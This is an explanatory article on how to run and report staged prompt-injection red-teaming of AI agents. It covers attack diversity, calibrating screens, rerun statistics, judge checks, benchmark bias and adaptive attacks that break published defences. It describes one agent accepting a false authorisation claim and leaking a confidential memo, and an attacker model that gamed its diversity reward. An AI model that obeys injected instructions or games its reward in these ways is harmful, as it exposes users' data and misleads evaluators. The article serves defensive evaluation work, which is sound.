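The number of successful attacks on a small model is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a tester has found. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, in *PIPETTE*. They collected each attacker's successful attacks on a small model, trained the same model to resist them, and then tried three other kinds of attack on it. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three over 40 scenarios.

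| Model and training method | RL-Hammer: attacks collected | Success after defence training | PISmith: attacks collected | Success after defence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 27.5% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying safe actions | 4,282 | 15.0% | 7,132 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 25.0% | 1,783 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying safe actions | 1,671 | 15.0% | 1,783 | 20.0% |

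In the first row, PISmith supplied two-thirds more attacks but produced the weaker defence, which failed in 19 scenarios, compared with 11 for the other. The other rows differ by one or two scenarios, and in one of them PISmith did slightly better. The thousands of extra successful attacks brought no clear benefit, though these results don't prove that more attacks make a defence worse.

He and colleagues think the likely reason is that many of the extra attacks were rewordings. To check, they had a language model describe how each attack redirects the agent, and reduced those descriptions to a set of basic strategies. They then scored how well the strategies explained a separate group of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early, while both attackers kept finding more successful attacks.

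Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward of

success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack).

If known strategies explain a successful attack almost completely, with a score of 0.9, the attack earns only 0.1. A successful attack with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing. PIPETTE-Red reached a coverage score of about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. Training on its attacks cut the attack success rate in the final test to 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with copying. But PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their variety from that of their number.

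An attacker can score well on simple measures of variety without finding anything new. RL-Hammer earned rewards for different-looking text by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar problem, in which one method kept producing injections close to the example it started from. Testers should therefore group attacks by how they redirect the agent, and have a person check a sample of the groups.

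A promotion rule can then reserve places for each technique. Suppose 1,000 attacks pass a screen, of which 900 use technique A, 60 use B and 40 use C. On the target, each A attack has a 50% chance of working, each B attack 10% and each C attack 5%, independently of the others. The testers can do only 100 runs on the target.

| Promotion rule | Runs of A / B / C | Expected successes | Chance of finding that B works | Chance of finding that C works |
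|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the pool | 90 / 6 / 4 | 46 | 47% | 19% |
| Roughly equal shares | 34 / 33 / 33 | 22 | 97% | 82% |

Equal shares halve the number of successes but are much more likely to reveal all three weaknesses, so they are better for a developer who wants to fix those weaknesses. An evaluator who wants an attack success rate can also use equal shares, but has to weight each result by its chance of selection, as in the audit described earlier.

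Testers should still promote several wordings of each technique to the stronger models. Kurakin and colleagues found that one of Argon's advantages as an attacker was its ability to rephrase an injection so that the target didn't treat it as suspicious. With only one wording per technique, testers could easily discard a good technique because it was poorly worded.

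## How is a staged protocol validated, and how should its results be reported?

Testers validate a staged protocol by showing that screening on the cheap model keeps most of the attacks that work on the target, and that the final results can be reproduced in runs not used to choose the attacks. To do this, they need to run attacks on both models, use new scenarios at each stage, repeat runs, and check the judge's verdicts against people's. They also have to redo some of this work whenever either model changes.

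### Calibrating the screen

A calibration set is the pilot set of candidates that testers run on both models before the main test. Testers use it to measure what share of the working attacks each possible pass mark would keep. The audit of rejected candidates measures this share after screening, but calibration comes early enough for testers to change the pass mark or the screening model.

The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends on how many attacks in the set work on the target. If 20 of 25 working attacks pass the screen, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 61% and 91%. Narrowing that range to about 10 points either side takes about 60 working attacks. If only 1% of candidates work, finding that many by random sampling takes about 6,000 candidates. Testing them all on the target would use up most of the 7,500 target tests that the screen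 saved in the earlier 10,000-candidate example.

Testers can instead add attacks that they already know work on the target, preferably ones that people developed directly on it. Attacks from an earlier staged test all passed that test's screen, so a similar screen will seem to keep nearly all of them.

Testers also need separate attacks for choosing a screen and for measuring it. Suppose ten screening models each keep 70% of working attacks, and testers compare them on 30 such attacks. If the models' misses are independent, the top scorer will appear to keep about 83%. It would keep about 70% of a second set of working attacks.

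### Fresh scenarios, and results for each goal

In CAISI's agent-hijacking experiments, first published in January 2025, the red team raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81% on office tasks that it had held back while writing its attacks. CAISI then tried the new attacks in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, where they also worked. This second test is more demanding because the held-back office tasks had the same tools and setting as the tasks the team had used.

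Each of the two percentages comes from the strongest attack in its group. Choosing that attack by its score on the test tasks makes it look slightly better than it is, but luck could hardly explain a 70-point gap.

Scenarios need checking as well. CAISI's staff fixed bugs in AgentDojo's default hijacking scenarios before relying on them. In a staged test, a broken scenario in which no attack can succeed lowers every candidate attack's score and may push good attacks below the pass mark.

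CAISI also found that success rates varied widely by goal. The average over its five malicious tasks was 57%, but some tasks had rates well above that and others well below. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and serious consequences. The rate for stealing large amounts of data was low, but CAISI argues that developers should still take such attacks seriously because they would do so much damage. A promotion rule based on the average could discard an attack that works only for data theft, so testers should apply the rule to each type of goal separately. Repeated attempts also matter, because trying each attack 25 times changed the rates for individual tasks considerably.

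### Why do chosen attacks do worse when rerun?

An attack that works once may have succeeded by luck. Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates contains 10 reliable attacks that work 90% of the time, 90 that work 20% of the time and 900 that work 1% of the time. If testers run each candidate once, about 36 will succeed: 9 reliable ones, 18 from the middle group and 9 from the weakest. Only about 33% of those 36 will succeed again when rerun.

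In general, if *p* is a candidate's true success rate and E means the average over the pool, the expected success rate on the rerun is

E[*p*²] / E[*p*].

The chosen attacks' expected success rate on the rerun equals the pool's average only if every candidate is equally good. The more the candidates differ in quality, the higher this rate is, but it reaches 100% only if every success came from an attack that always works.

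The table shows what happens if testers keep rerunning the survivors and drop any that fail.

| Runs passed in a row | Candidates left | Reliable attacks left (of 10) | Success rate on the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 33% |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 68% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 84% |

The second and third rounds take only 48 extra runs and remove nearly all the weak attacks. They also remove almost all of the 90 attacks that work 20% of the time, although an attacker who tries one of these attacks ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore use repeated runs to measure each attack's success rate rather than to drop every attack that fails once. When they calculate an attack's final score, they should also exclude the run that led to its selection.

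The Arena's transfer matrix shows this effect on its diagonal, where Dziemian and colleagues reran each attack on the model it had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT families, the rerun success rate was 50% or more, about the same as for more vulnerable models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1 Premier. Anyone who counted only the original results would have expected 100%.

But 50% is about 100 times the 0.5% success rate of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt on Opus had been equally likely to succeed, only about 0.5% of the successful ones would have worked again. The competition therefore did pick out much better attacks, even though they were less reliable than a single success would suggest.

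The failed reruns probably have causes besides the agent's own randomness. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so they could submit the favourable ones. A language model judged most of the responses, and its scores may vary between runs. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that running each attack once may give unreliable results, and say several runs would be better.

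### Checking the judge

Testers can use a few known cases to check a program that looks for a particular tool call, but they need to check a judge that reads the agent's reply against human labels. FAR.AI made this comparison and found that error rates can differ between domains, but most of the models in its labelled sample were not the ones it ranked. Testers should therefore sample recorded successes and recorded failures separately for each model and stage, and hide the judge's verdicts from the people labelling the samples.

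Suppose a judge records 40 successes in 2,000 target runs. People check all 40 and confirm 30. They also check 200 of the 1,960 recorded failures and find one real success, which suggests about 10 among all 1,960. The corrected count is still 40, so the attack success rate is unchanged, even though a quarter of the recorded successes were failures. The correction is uncertain, because one success in a sample of 200 is compatible with anything from almost no missed successes to about 54.

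Measured attack success depends on the judge's pass mark as well as its accuracy. The Arena judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10, and an attack needed about 7 on every criterion to pass. Dziemian and colleagues based this mark on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. In one of their rubrics, a reply that complies but hints that something is odd scores 4 to 6, so the attack fails. A tester who cares mainly about the harmful action would count the same attack as a success.

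### When either model changes

A screen's sensitivity depends on both the screening model and the target, so a new version of either makes the old estimate unreliable. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or safeguards can also make it unreliable.

When the target changes, testers have to add attacks developed on the new target to the old calibration set before they can trust the screen again. Results from the old attacks alone can mislead, since the model that CAISI's red team broke had resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor. Some of the old attacks also stop working. If the number of working attacks fell in the same proportion as in the Arena's pool between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (from 45% to 16%), 60 would become about 21.

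Testers can detect unannounced changes to a hosted model by regularly rerunning a fixed set of attacks on both models. If 50 of 100 attacks worked the first time and only 35 work later, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the testers should recalibrate.

### What do benchmarks built from past successes inherit?

Many agent benchmarks have already been screened, because their makers keep only attacks that worked on some earlier model. Bazinska and colleagues built the b3 benchmark this way. They randomly assigned each participant to one of seven models, then reran the successful attacks, those scoring above 75 out of 100, on all seven. Each of the ten agents had three levels of defence: a basic set of instructions, a stricter set, and a version in which the same model also acted as a judge to block attacks. For each of the 30 combinations of agent and defence, they kept the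 seven attacks with the highest average scores across the models. The resulting 210 attacks are about 0.1% of everything that participants wrote.

The selected attacks average 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks that the researchers released publicly. The researchers reran only attacks that had scored above 0.75 in the contest, so the 0.18 average shows that one high score can be weak evidence that an attack will work again. Scores fell partly because some of the original successes were lucky, and partly because the researchers tried the attacks on other models and other levels of defence. The 0.56 may be slightly too high if it comes from the same runs that the researchers used to select the attacks.

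The seven models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the benchmark contains attacks that work well on models of that generation. Bazinska and colleagues report that newer models are more secure than their predecessors and suggest this is because they follow instructions better. That may be true, but the selection would make newer models look more secure anyway, because nobody wrote or chose the attacks to work on them. The most secure model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was not one of the seven. Collecting attacks on the newer models and selecting them by the same rule would show how much of the improvement is real.

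The stability of the benchmark's ranking doesn't rule out this bias, because a different selection from the same contest would also lack attacks developed on the newer models. The benchmark's confidence intervals don't account for the bias either. Bazinska and colleagues calculate them by resampling each attack's repeated runs while keeping the 210 attacks fixed, so the intervals measure only how much the scores vary between runs.

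The Arena's benchmark has a similar bias because it contains 344 attacks that first broke Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that first broke Opus 4.5. The overall attack success rate against Opus on the benchmark is 2.5%. If each of the 13 source models counted equally, the rate would be at least 4.8%, because the attacks that first broke Opus and Sonnet would count for more. Both figures are correct, but they describe different mixtures of attacks.

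Public attack sets can be even less representative, because their makers often weaken them for safety. Dziemian explains that the 95 published Qwen attacks were safe to release because they had failed on closed models. A success rate near zero when running them on a closed model therefore mostly reflects how Gray Swan chose them.

### What can a clean result show?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attacks came from gradient-based search (which uses the model's internal calculations to improve a text), reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites promising attacks, and a contest with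 over 500 people.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to tell the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the rewriting search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In the contest, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

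Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring. Manual checks are especially important for adaptive attacks, because a search guided by a judge's scores may find texts that fool the judge without hijacking the agent.

The study shows that these defences can be broken, but not how few resources that takes. The researchers assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, gave them access to the model's internals in some tests, and chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence. They also warn that the results don't allow a fair comparison between defences. A defence that stops 99% of static attacks may still protect users from attackers who only reuse known attacks.

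A clean result on screened static attacks shows that the target resisted those attacks under the conditions of the test. Combined with a random audit of the rejected candidates, it also sets an upper limit on the share of the pool that works. Testers can rerun the same attacks on a new version of an agent to check whether it has become more vulnerable to known kinds of attack. But the result reveals little about how the target would fare against an attacker who adapts, whether a person or a trained model.

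To see how little, suppose testers think a target has a 50% chance of resisting adaptive attacks. If it does resist them, it has a 95% chance of passing the static test. If it doesn't, it still has an 80% chance. By Bayes' rule, a pass then raises the testers' estimate from 50% to only

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 54%.

A failure would lower it to 20%. The 80% is an assumption, and the 12 defences can't be used to estimate the real figure, because researchers are more likely to publish defences that did well in their own tests. But they do show that defences pass static tests and then fail adaptive ones often enough to worry about.

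### Who tests the testing tool?

A clean result can also mean that the testing tool never delivered a good attack. Several companies and open-source projects offer automated red-teaming services that write attacks, send them to an agent and judge the outcome. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that evaluates these services instead of the agents.

GreyZone has 46 scenarios in ten open-source agent applications, including a coding agent, an email assistant and a trading agent. Each scenario fixes the starting state, the security rule, the attacker's goal and what the attacker may do. A separate program, called an oracle, checks whether the violation happened. In one shopping scenario, it checks the agent's outgoing email for real customer data. The benchmark records the service's verdict separately, so researchers can see where the two differ.

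GreyZone also separates attacks that the agent resisted from runs that failed because of an error. A staged protocol needs the same distinction, because an attack can't be judged if its message never reached the agent. Testers also restore each application to its starting state between runs, because an attack that changed the agent's stored memory could otherwise affect the next run.

So far, Zhou and colleagues have published only two case studies, both of the service Promptfoo. In the first, Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent but never got it to reveal a secret key. In the second, it got an office assistant to obtain a confidential memo from another agent and post it in a group chat. The assistant refused the first three messages, accepted a false claim of authorisation in the fourth and disclosed the information after the fifth. A test limited to three messages would have recorded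 the attack as a failure.

These two results don't show how good Promptfoo is or which application is safer, because Zhou and colleagues report one attack sequence per scenario and the two agents ran on different models. They plan to compare more services across the benchmark.

Testers can run a simpler check on their own protocol by adding attacks already known to work to the pool without telling whoever runs the later stages. If they add ten and only four are confirmed as successes, they can find out whether the screen, the delivery software or the judge is at fault by checking the stage at which each of the other six was lost.

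### How to read a current leaderboard

*FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, gives scores with confidence intervals. It combines GDPval, a set of professional tasks, with attacks based on those the company's threat-intelligence team has found in the real world. All 22 models ran at medium reasoning effort, and the table shows six of them.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
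|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The gap between Grok 4.5 and the others is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of neighbouring models at the top is uncertain. Carbon and Argon, for example, differ by less than two points.

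The leaderboard labels these results "k=5", which could mean at least two things. Every percentage fits a total of 210 results, so PromptArmor may have run 42 cases five times each. It may also have used 210 cases and counted a success if any of five attempts worked. The difference matters for both the score and the interval:

- **With 42 cases run five times each**, the intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be for 210 independent results, but five runs of the same case tend to agree. If their correlation were 0.5, the interval for Claude Fable 5.2 would widen from ±4.2 to about ±7.3 points.
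- **With success in any of five attempts**, a 10% score would correspond to a rate of only about 2.1% per attempt, if attempts were independent and all cases equally vulnerable.

Screening could also affect the ranking. PromptArmor's overview presents high success rates on frontier models as a strength of the benchmark, which gives the company a reason to keep attacks that succeed. The overview explains where the attacks come from, but not whether the company dropped any that failed in early trials. If it did, the models it used for those trials would look more vulnerable than the rest.

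### What a report should state

Published results for a single model can range from 0% to over 80%, partly because testers allow different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts its attacks to the model. The table compares these results with those described earlier.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate | What the testers counted |
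|---|---|---|
| Arena competition | 0.5% | All attempts by participants |
| Arena reruns | 2.5% | One run of each of 2,679 past successes |
| Desktop tests by Liao and colleagues | 83% | 46 runs of attacks chosen for their high success rates |
| Shade, coding | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% | Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Shade, computer use with extended thinking | 0% | Success within 200 attempts |

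If the coding attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have given a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and over 99% in 100. The ten-attempt figure is close to the actual result, but the 100-attempt figure is far too high. Readers therefore can't reliably calculate the result for 100 attempts from the result for one, so the report has to give both.

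The report should also say which defences were active. The 31.5% in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* is the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning mode on and its extra safeguards off. With the safeguards on, the rate was 0.5%. Anthropic also reports the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is usually higher than the share of attempts that succeeded. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 instead gives a robustness score, where higher is better, and covers only known attacks.

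A report on a staged test needs several more details. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 candidates, with some details added for illustration.

| What to report | Example | How it changes the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates at each stage | 10,000 screened, 2,000 promoted, 60 successful | The same 60 successes are 3% of promoted candidates but 0.6% of the pool |
| Promotion rule and when testers set it | At least one success in four runs, set before screening | A stricter rule may reject more working attacks, and a rule set afterwards may favour certain results |
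| Screening model, version and settings | Claude Haiku 5.5, with the date and reasoning setting | The calibration may not hold for another version or setting |
| Audit results | 2 successes among 400 of the 8,000 rejected candidates | The estimated ASR rises from 0.6% to 1%, with a range of 0.65–2% |
| Attempts allowed | One target run per attack, with no rewriting | An attacker who can retry or adapt will probably succeed more often |
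| Judge errors | People confirmed all 62 successes and found none among 300 recorded failures | Up to 1% of recorded failures could still be successes, which could double the ASR |
| ASR denominator | All 10,000 candidates, with audit results weighted | Readers can't compare it with a rate per promoted attack, per attempt or per scenario |

Testers can publish all of these details without releasing any attack text.
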